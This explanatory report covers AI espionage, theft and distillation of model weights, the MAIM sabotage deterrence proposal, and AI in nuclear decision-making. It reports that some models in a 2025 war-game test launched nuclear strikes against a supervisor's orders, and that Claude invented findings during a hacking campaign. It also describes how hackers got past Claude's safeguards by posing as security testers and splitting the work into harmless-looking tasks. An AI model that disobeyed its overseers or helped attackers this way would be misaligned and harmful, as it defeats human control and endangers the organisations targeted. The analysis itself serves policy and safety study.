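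Much of the disagreement therefore depends on when people expect AGI, since Chinese chips will probably stay behind US chips until at least 2030. Someone who expects AGI before then can accept that the controls are helping to create a stronger Chinese chip industry, because it will come too late to matter. This effect should worry people who expect AGI in the 2040s, because China may no longer need US chips by then.

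## Stealing and sabotaging AI: state hackers and the proposal for deterrence by sabotage

A government that cannot buy enough chips can try to steal a finished model from its rival, or sabotage the rival's work so that neither side pulls ahead. States already use AI for ordinary spying. Since 2025, three American authors have argued that the threat of sabotage could deter any great power from trying to dominate the world with AI.

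### AI in state espionage

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

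The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness or taking data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

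Claude also made the hackers' work harder by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Anthropic included no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder, and did not explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of these models than other users could. A handful of break-ins among 30 targets is also a modest result. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is Anthropic's own estimate and depends on what counts as a piece of work.

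A Russian case from 2026 is better supported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected state espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole drone technology and the mail of government and diplomatic staff. This time Anthropic published technical indicators and said its findings matched earlier public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July.

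The Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, altered it. Defenders usually slow spies down by learning to detect their tools, which forces the spies to build new ones. If AI can do the rebuilding, detection slows them down much less. Anthropic adds that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now change their tools faster than defenders can respond.

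AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. CyberScoop highlights a group from the same report that included Chinese undergraduates. In one month, the group used Claude to find more than a dozen possible software flaws that the makers may not have known about. Investigators used to treat that level of skill as a sign that a state was behind an attack. A government that retaliates after a sophisticated attack is now more likely to punish the wrong party.

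These cases probably leave out the most careful state hackers, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on another Anthropic study, points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring.

### What a state gains by stealing weights

Neither campaign is known to have taken the weights of a frontier model, which would be far more valuable than most of what the hackers got. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief with the weights would therefore avoid nearly all the expense.

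Theft can also destroy the lead that a developer hoped to use for safety work. In the Armstrong model, with an enmity of 0.5, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent. Fear of theft could have a similar effect. A developer that expects spies to copy its next model has less reason to spend six months making it safe, because the copy may be in use before then.

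A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, as users of open models can. The thief may also find a copy that has none, because companies keep such versions for research. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that these internal models need stronger protection than the ones companies sell.

A stolen model would still not make China an equal, because China has much less computing power to run copies. The victim would also keep improving its own model, so the thief would have to break in again or make its own improvements to keep up.

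Stolen know-how might be useful for longer, because the thief could apply it to its own models. It is also harder to protect. A later RAND study notes that a company can keep weights in one place, while the ideas behind them are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should be able to stop.

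| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and standard commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, and two independent layers of security |
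| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those powers | A completely isolated network, and eight layers |

The last two levels differ in how much priority the state gives to stealing the model. SL4 is meant to withstand the kind of operation that a leading cyber power can carry out more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations it considers most important.

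The large size of model weights helps defenders. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, an intruder would need about seven and a half months to copy it, which gives the security team plenty of time to notice. A model's design is much smaller, and an engineer may be able to remember it.

The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

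A non-profit task force has since begun to work out what SL5 would involve, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker could spend several years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and could use access its government had built up over decades.

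The draft standard would cut the developer's network off from the outside world. The weights would stay in separate enclaves, each inside a single building, and only approved code could run there. Staff would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which companies increasingly want to do.

No company could serve millions of customers from a network like this. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to fully automating AI research and whose best model is worth more inside the company than on the market. Many of the precautions against spies could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because they would make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to computers outside the building.

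### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies have reached roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. Companies do not publish enough for outsiders to check these estimates, but both imply that a determined state could probably break into their systems.

Recent security incidents at Anthropic support the lower estimates. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release. A month earlier, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. Using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights, but a spy could also exploit a careless contractor.

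Competition discourages companies from doing much better. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. Anthropic also says that making its models highly robust against misuse by states would be difficult or impossible for one company alone. An earlier review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Google DeepMind's security plans went no higher than SL4.

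This is a fairly clear case for government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that each extra layer of security costs a company more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Companies also lack the counterintelligence services that could identify a foreign agent on their staff. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the US government to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility. That would bring some of the government control and dangers of soft nationalisation.

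The task force wants companies to have the ability, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. Even if both schedules hold, a company could have the world's most valuable model for a year before it could protect that model from a determined state.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer copy much of a model's ability without hacking into its developer's systems. Companies routinely distil their own models. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, gives the example of Google's small Gemini Flash models, which learn from larger Gemini models. Academic researchers often distil companies' models too.

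Unlike theft, which gives the thief the model itself, distillation gives the copier only an imitation, and the copier must still supply its own chips and much of its own expertise. Distillation also requires access to the original, so the copier cannot distil a model that a rival keeps entirely in-house.

In an advisory announced by the NSA in September 2026, three US agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. TechRadar reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year and said that Beijing valued the protection of intellectual property.

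The same week, Anthropic reported more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July that it attributed to Alibaba, and more than 23 million that it attributed to Moonshot. The companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic closed one group, Alibaba moved to another. Anthropic competes with these companies and has asked Washington to act against them, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

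Its evidence also suggests that the Chinese state was not closely directing the work. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. One customer, probably connected to the People's Liberation Army, was analysing surveillance footage, some of it from cameras outside military buildings. Moonshot sent this to an American company, which Beijing is unlikely to have ordered.

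Like theft, distillation is dangerous partly because the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers it learned from barely mentioned those subjects. Strong safeguards on the original still help. Z.ai tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up, and moved to models it thought had weaker protection.

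Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's countermeasures will worry Chinese laboratories much. Restricting access may be the best protection, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. But if companies keep their most powerful models to themselves, rivals will have more reason to steal them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

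*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published in March 2025.

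AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has reason to stop a rival's project that is getting close to superintelligence, because the rival could either use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put every country in danger. It adds that the threat alone might be enough to stop the project.

The state would begin by spying on the project to learn how far it had got. It could then interfere secretly, for instance by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, it might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling. The last resort would be a physical attack on the building, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary.

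*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence by sabotage largely exists already, because AI projects are easy to spy on and easy to disrupt. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance has little reason to fund one. The paper also opposes a government-run AGI project like the Manhattan Project, because rivals would notice it and could try to disable it. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that states make clear which projects they would attack, avoid attacking ordinary commercial AI, and build large data centres away from cities.

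The strategy has three parts, which the CAIS Action Fund lists as deterrence, nonproliferation and competition. Terrorists have no data centre to threaten, so nonproliferation would use chip controls, information security and safeguards in the models to keep dangerous AI away from them. Competition would strengthen the country through measures such as making more AI chips at home and writing laws for AI agents.

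Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics of the proposal at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a doctrine, so it is better to agree on measures that make the temptation less dangerous. This answers anyone who thinks the world could simply choose to have no sabotage, but it does not establish that the threat of sabotage would deter states.

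### Seeing a breakthrough in time

A state can only sabotage a rival's project if it knows about it. The decisive advance might be a better method run on existing chips, and satellites would not detect it. If AI then sped up its own development, the state might have only weeks to learn of the advance, convince its leaders and act.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies to get inside a rival's project long before it succeeds, by reading messages and recruiting staff. That is plausible while companies' security is at about SL3. But intelligence agencies can miss a rival's progress, as the CIA did with the first Soviet atomic bomb. A false alarm like the missile gap would be worse under MAIM, because it could lead a state to attack a harmless project.

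States would also have to know what triggers an attack. AI improves gradually, and no single model obviously makes its owner dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve very quickly. Such a recursion is a better trigger than superintelligence because it comes earlier and involves an activity that spies could look for.

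The line is still blurred, because AI already helps to build its successors and the human share of the work could shrink gradually. A defender of MAIM can answer that a vague line also deters, since a cautious government will stay well back from it, but a less cautious one may keep advancing its AI projects to see what its rival will tolerate. Each side would also have to trust that the other had understood its warnings, and neither the United States nor China has publicly said which AI projects it would attack.

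### Delay and the nuclear comparison

Sabotage might only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI project could also recover if it had copies of its weights and code elsewhere, although replacing hundreds of thousands of chips would take time.

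For supporters of MAIM, sabotage could be useful even if it only delayed a project. According to Longterm Wiki, they hope MAIM could help states build cooperation and verification, and a year's delay could give governments time to negotiate. States could also repeat the threat. But a state that had just lost a data centre might be unwilling to negotiate, and would probably hide the next one better.

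Sabotage is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a state and its project costs 10. If the worst a rival can do is ruin the project, the state can expect to gain by starting it unless sabotage works more than 90 per cent of the time. If the rival instead threatens nuclear retaliation that would do the state 1,000 in damage, a 9 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the expected gain. A nuclear threat can therefore deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out, while MAIM requires very reliable sabotage.

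The timing also differs. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait, because its submarines will survive an attack and can strike back. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds and may lose the chance if it waits, which encourages haste in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM to nuclear deterrence, and the comparison holds in one respect, since each side would restrain itself for fear of what the other would do. The bombing of the Iraqi reactor is a closer comparison for the sabotage itself.

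### Escalation to war

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to start with the least violent methods and to put data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. Both would help, but a government that had lost its most important technology project might retaliate against something other than a data centre. An attack on a power supply could also cut off homes and hospitals that use the same grid.

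Secret sabotage also carries the risk that a government will misjudge what caused a failure. Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might mistake a hardware fault for an attack. It might also blame a state for an attack by a criminal group. Both mistakes become more likely if AI has made it harder to recognise a state's work, as the 2026 cases suggest.

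If Fearon is right that AGI cannot protect a country from nuclear retaliation, MAIM has a deeper problem. A nuclear-armed state would have less to fear from another country building AGI first, and less reason to risk a war by attacking its data centres, so the threat of sabotage would be less believable. Hendrycks and colleagues can still argue from the other half of their premise, that a loss of control would endanger a nuclear power as much as anyone. But a government would have to take that danger very seriously to attack another nuclear power over it.

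### When a laboratory is too secure to sabotage

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage, which conflicts with efforts to protect them from theft. The SL5 draft is meant to keep a project's models intact and available as well as secret, so it would defend against sabotage too. Foreign spies would also learn much less about a project that used an isolated network and carefully vetted staff.

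The strategy's nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors, so one option is to secure laboratories against criminals but leave them vulnerable to the major powers. That is roughly SL3, where companies are now. However, a state that can hack in to sabotage a training run can often copy the weights as well. The United States would be accepting the theft of its best models in exchange for deterrence, and a state that stole one might fail to keep it from others.

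SL5 would mostly rule out the quieter methods of sabotage, but an isolated network would not protect a laboratory from a missile strike. A worried rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and doing something much closer to war. The months before a laboratory became secure could be especially tense. Since the draft standard is mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, a rival that saw one switching to SL5 might conclude that the breakthrough was near and that it had only a few months left to interfere.

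Inspections that both sides agreed to could reassure a rival without leaving the laboratory open to thieves. They would have to begin before the laboratory closed itself off, while the rival still had other ways to check what the inspectors were shown.

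## AI in nuclear and military decisions

Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and choose targets. No government has publicly proposed letting a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But a president making that decision may depend on AI to warn of an attack, judge who launched it and list possible responses. AI could therefore help cause a nuclear war even if people kept every formal power they have today.

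### From warning to attack

Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, radars track the missiles, and officers judge whether an attack is real. On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

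AI could make such errors rarer by comparing more kinds of evidence. But a nuclear attack is so unlikely on any given day that even with a very good system, almost all alarms would be false. Suppose the daily chance of an attack is one in a million, and a system gives a false alarm once every thousand days, or about once in three years. Even if it never misses a real attack, only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. Officers would then see an alarm only about once in 27 years, and after decades without an error they might be much more willing to believe it.

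Developers also have no real attacks of this kind to train or test a system on. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI short of superintelligence could overlook things people grasp intuitively, and Petrov's reasoning is a good example of what such a system might miss.

After a warning, staff summarise the intelligence and draw up options. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that existing systems could contribute to disaster at this stage by amplifying people's mental blind spots and burying leaders in information. An AI summary could mislead a president even if every statement in it were true, for instance by leaving out the option to wait. An adversary could also plant doctored images or documents where it expects the system to find them. If the deception worked, the government might enter a crisis without knowing that someone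 had tampered with its advice.

The best evidence that people over-trust these systems comes from conventional targeting. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers had classified the planes as enemy missiles, and the crews had very little time to question the classification. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, though they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, human approval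 of each strike provided very little protection against the system's errors.

Time pressure makes all these failures more likely. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. After officers confirm the launch and brief the president, perhaps ten minutes remain to decide. Faster analysis with AI could leave more time. But if a rival uses AI to plan and carry out attacks faster, leaders may have no more time than before and less understanding of what they are approving.

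### The Soviet "dead hand"

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers call the "dead hand", entered service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions, while the system checked whether it could still reach the general staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the general staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets to fly over the country and transmit the launch order to the surviving missiles.

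Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter without the officers and, by most accounts, rejected it. The system is therefore a weaker precedent for fully automated retaliation than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. But it did automate the judgement that an attack had taken place, and the officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond the sensor data.

A system like this can also make a crisis safer. Leaders can wait out an ambiguous warning if they are sure their own deaths would not prevent retaliation. In 2019 two American defence analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based equivalent for the United States because they thought new weapons would leave the president too little time to respond. Automation may also make a threat more believable, because fewer people might back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found some support for this in experiments.

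However, states can get the same assurance in less dangerous ways. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, which leaves the decision with people who can look for other evidence. A state without survivable submarines has fewer alternatives. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground, and these are also the states most likely to have unreliable sensors.

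### Early war games with language models

Since 2024, researchers have put language models in command of simulated countries to see how readily the models escalate conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to run eight invented nations. The models chose from actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated to some degree, often at hard-to-predict moments, and some started arms races. They rarely used nuclear weapons, and they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

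*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. Models and experts broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. The models were also poor at simulating particular people, since telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had little effect on their choices.

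Later models were not obviously safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. In the test, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment that drew the most attention. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

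On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as threats to destroy cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

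| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranks a threat against cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a game with only the threat still counts. He mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were in three separate games that ended without a strike, the figure for actual use would be 17 out of 21 games, or 81 per cent. The simulation also produced accidents that replaced a model's nuclear-level move with a more severe one, which could turn a threat into a strike.

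GPT-5.2 was far more likely to escalate when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it appeared restrained for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on turn 19. An accident turned this into full nuclear war, as also happened in one other game. GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war deliberately. Gemini did so once, also in a game with a deadline.

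GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious to a tester who saw only the open-ended games. Deadlines may not fully explain why it was less cautious in the other games, because those games also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read a reminder of the taboo against nuclear weapons, along with a statement that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

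The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action each turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Nuclear combat weakened both armies, but the scoring had no separate penalty for dead civilians. This makes it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. Nuclear threats worked badly, and opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after moves at the nuclear level.

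### Do the results hold up?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected AI players to escalate in their game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The models could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. They repeatedly found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began to use nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The evidence is weak because each version was run only a few times, but it suggests that the goal a model is given may matter as much as the model itself.

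*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports an experiment that fits that explanation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons. The prompt described a board game in which the leadership expected to win and a launch would bring victory with no retaliation. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every condition, even when their side was about to win anyway.

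Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions also varied with language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese, where it was more likely to mention human lives and moral consequences. A safety test in one language may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will advise an ally's general staff in another.

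The largest study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but they recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers.

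GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the larger experiments. It nearly always launched in Touchent's game, reached the level of tactical use in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's, and almost never recommended a strike in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. Some of this difference arises because a game contains many decisions, so small chances add up. If each of two players had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, the chance that at least one would do so within 16 turns would be about 48 per cent. The rest probably comes from the set-up, since a model ordered to win a game has a different task from one asked to recommend a policy.

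The advice was also unstable. All five answers to a crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see that the answer could change. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

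These experiments all used models that companies have since replaced, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament with the leading models of late 2026. The closest is an informal test by the writer Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. In one scenario, bombing a missile battery would kill 1,000 enemy civilians but stop an attack that would kill 1,000 of the country's own. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The samples are small, but the result is a good reason to test each version of a model separately.

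### What the games show about governments

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models produce data about language models and reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Real leaders, unlike models, have advisers, domestic rivals and families in the cities at risk. Panda and Reddie also suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

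Payne suggests another explanation, that models lack the human fear of nuclear war. He adds that the human record may be less reassuring than it looks, because it covers only 80 years and no leader has yet faced every kind of pressure.

The experiments are more useful for testing a model as an adviser. A defence ministry that plans to use a model for crisis analysis should want to know whether a deadline, a change of language or a second attempt would alter the model's advice. But experiments that involve only models cannot measure how much that advice would sway an official. Researchers would need to give experienced people the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their decisions.

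Armed forces also want to use models to run their own war games, which carries a separate risk. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, points out that in such games a model may both choose a player's move and determine its outcome. If the model tends to describe ambiguous actions as hostile, officers could conclude from the game that war is harder to avoid than it is. Matlin wants no such game to influence military plans unless its users can make a safety case that others can audit.

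### What armed forces are building

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. Its leading projects include developing AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking targets, and finding and testing new ways of fighting with AI. The strategy sets a goal of using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it calls for contracts that allow any lawful use, the demand that Anthropic refused. It also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment (a slight mismatch between an AI's goals and its users').

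Thirty days is very little time to test a new model for unstable advice. The pressure to adopt AI quickly has continued since. In a June memo, President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and directed the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

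The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command has no announced role in nuclear decisions. Since 2022, US nuclear policy has required a person "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

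China's nearest equivalent to the AI-first strategy is "intelligentised warfare", its armed forces' term for using AI in command, intelligence and weapons. In 2024 researchers at a Chinese military university described an "AI commander" that led forces in computer war games, though they confined it to simulations. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. If so, the reliability of its warning systems will matter much more than it did when China planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating.

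Russia formed a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2025, the closest counterpart to the American command. Russian commanders have said that Perimeter still works. The war in Ukraine has given both sides a practical reason to automate attacks. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself is more likely to hit it. An army that keeps making technical fixes like this can gradually lose human control without deciding to give it up.

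### Pledges to keep people in control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It is a political statement, not a legally binding treaty, so a later leader can abandon it. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could let AI detect an attack, identify the attacker and recommend a response, and still honor the commitment as long as a person gave the order.

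Neither country can check whether the other is complying. The relevant software is in some of the most secret systems either government has, and engineers could change it soon after an inspection. But each side has its own reason to keep the promise, because leaders rarely want to give up control of their nuclear weapons. That reason would be weakest in a government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter.

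Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that people will stay in control, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. In 2022 North Korea adopted a law providing for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Automation would make such a policy easier to carry out, though the law does not specify that a machine would give the order.

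A broader pledge followed Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

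Bessent's first statement covers any military decision, including a drone's choice of a single vehicle to attack, while his second covers only major operations and would not cover most autonomous weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who glances at a computer's recommendation for 20 seconds is involved. No published text settles which version the leaders meant, and nobody has described a way to check whether the pledge is being kept. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

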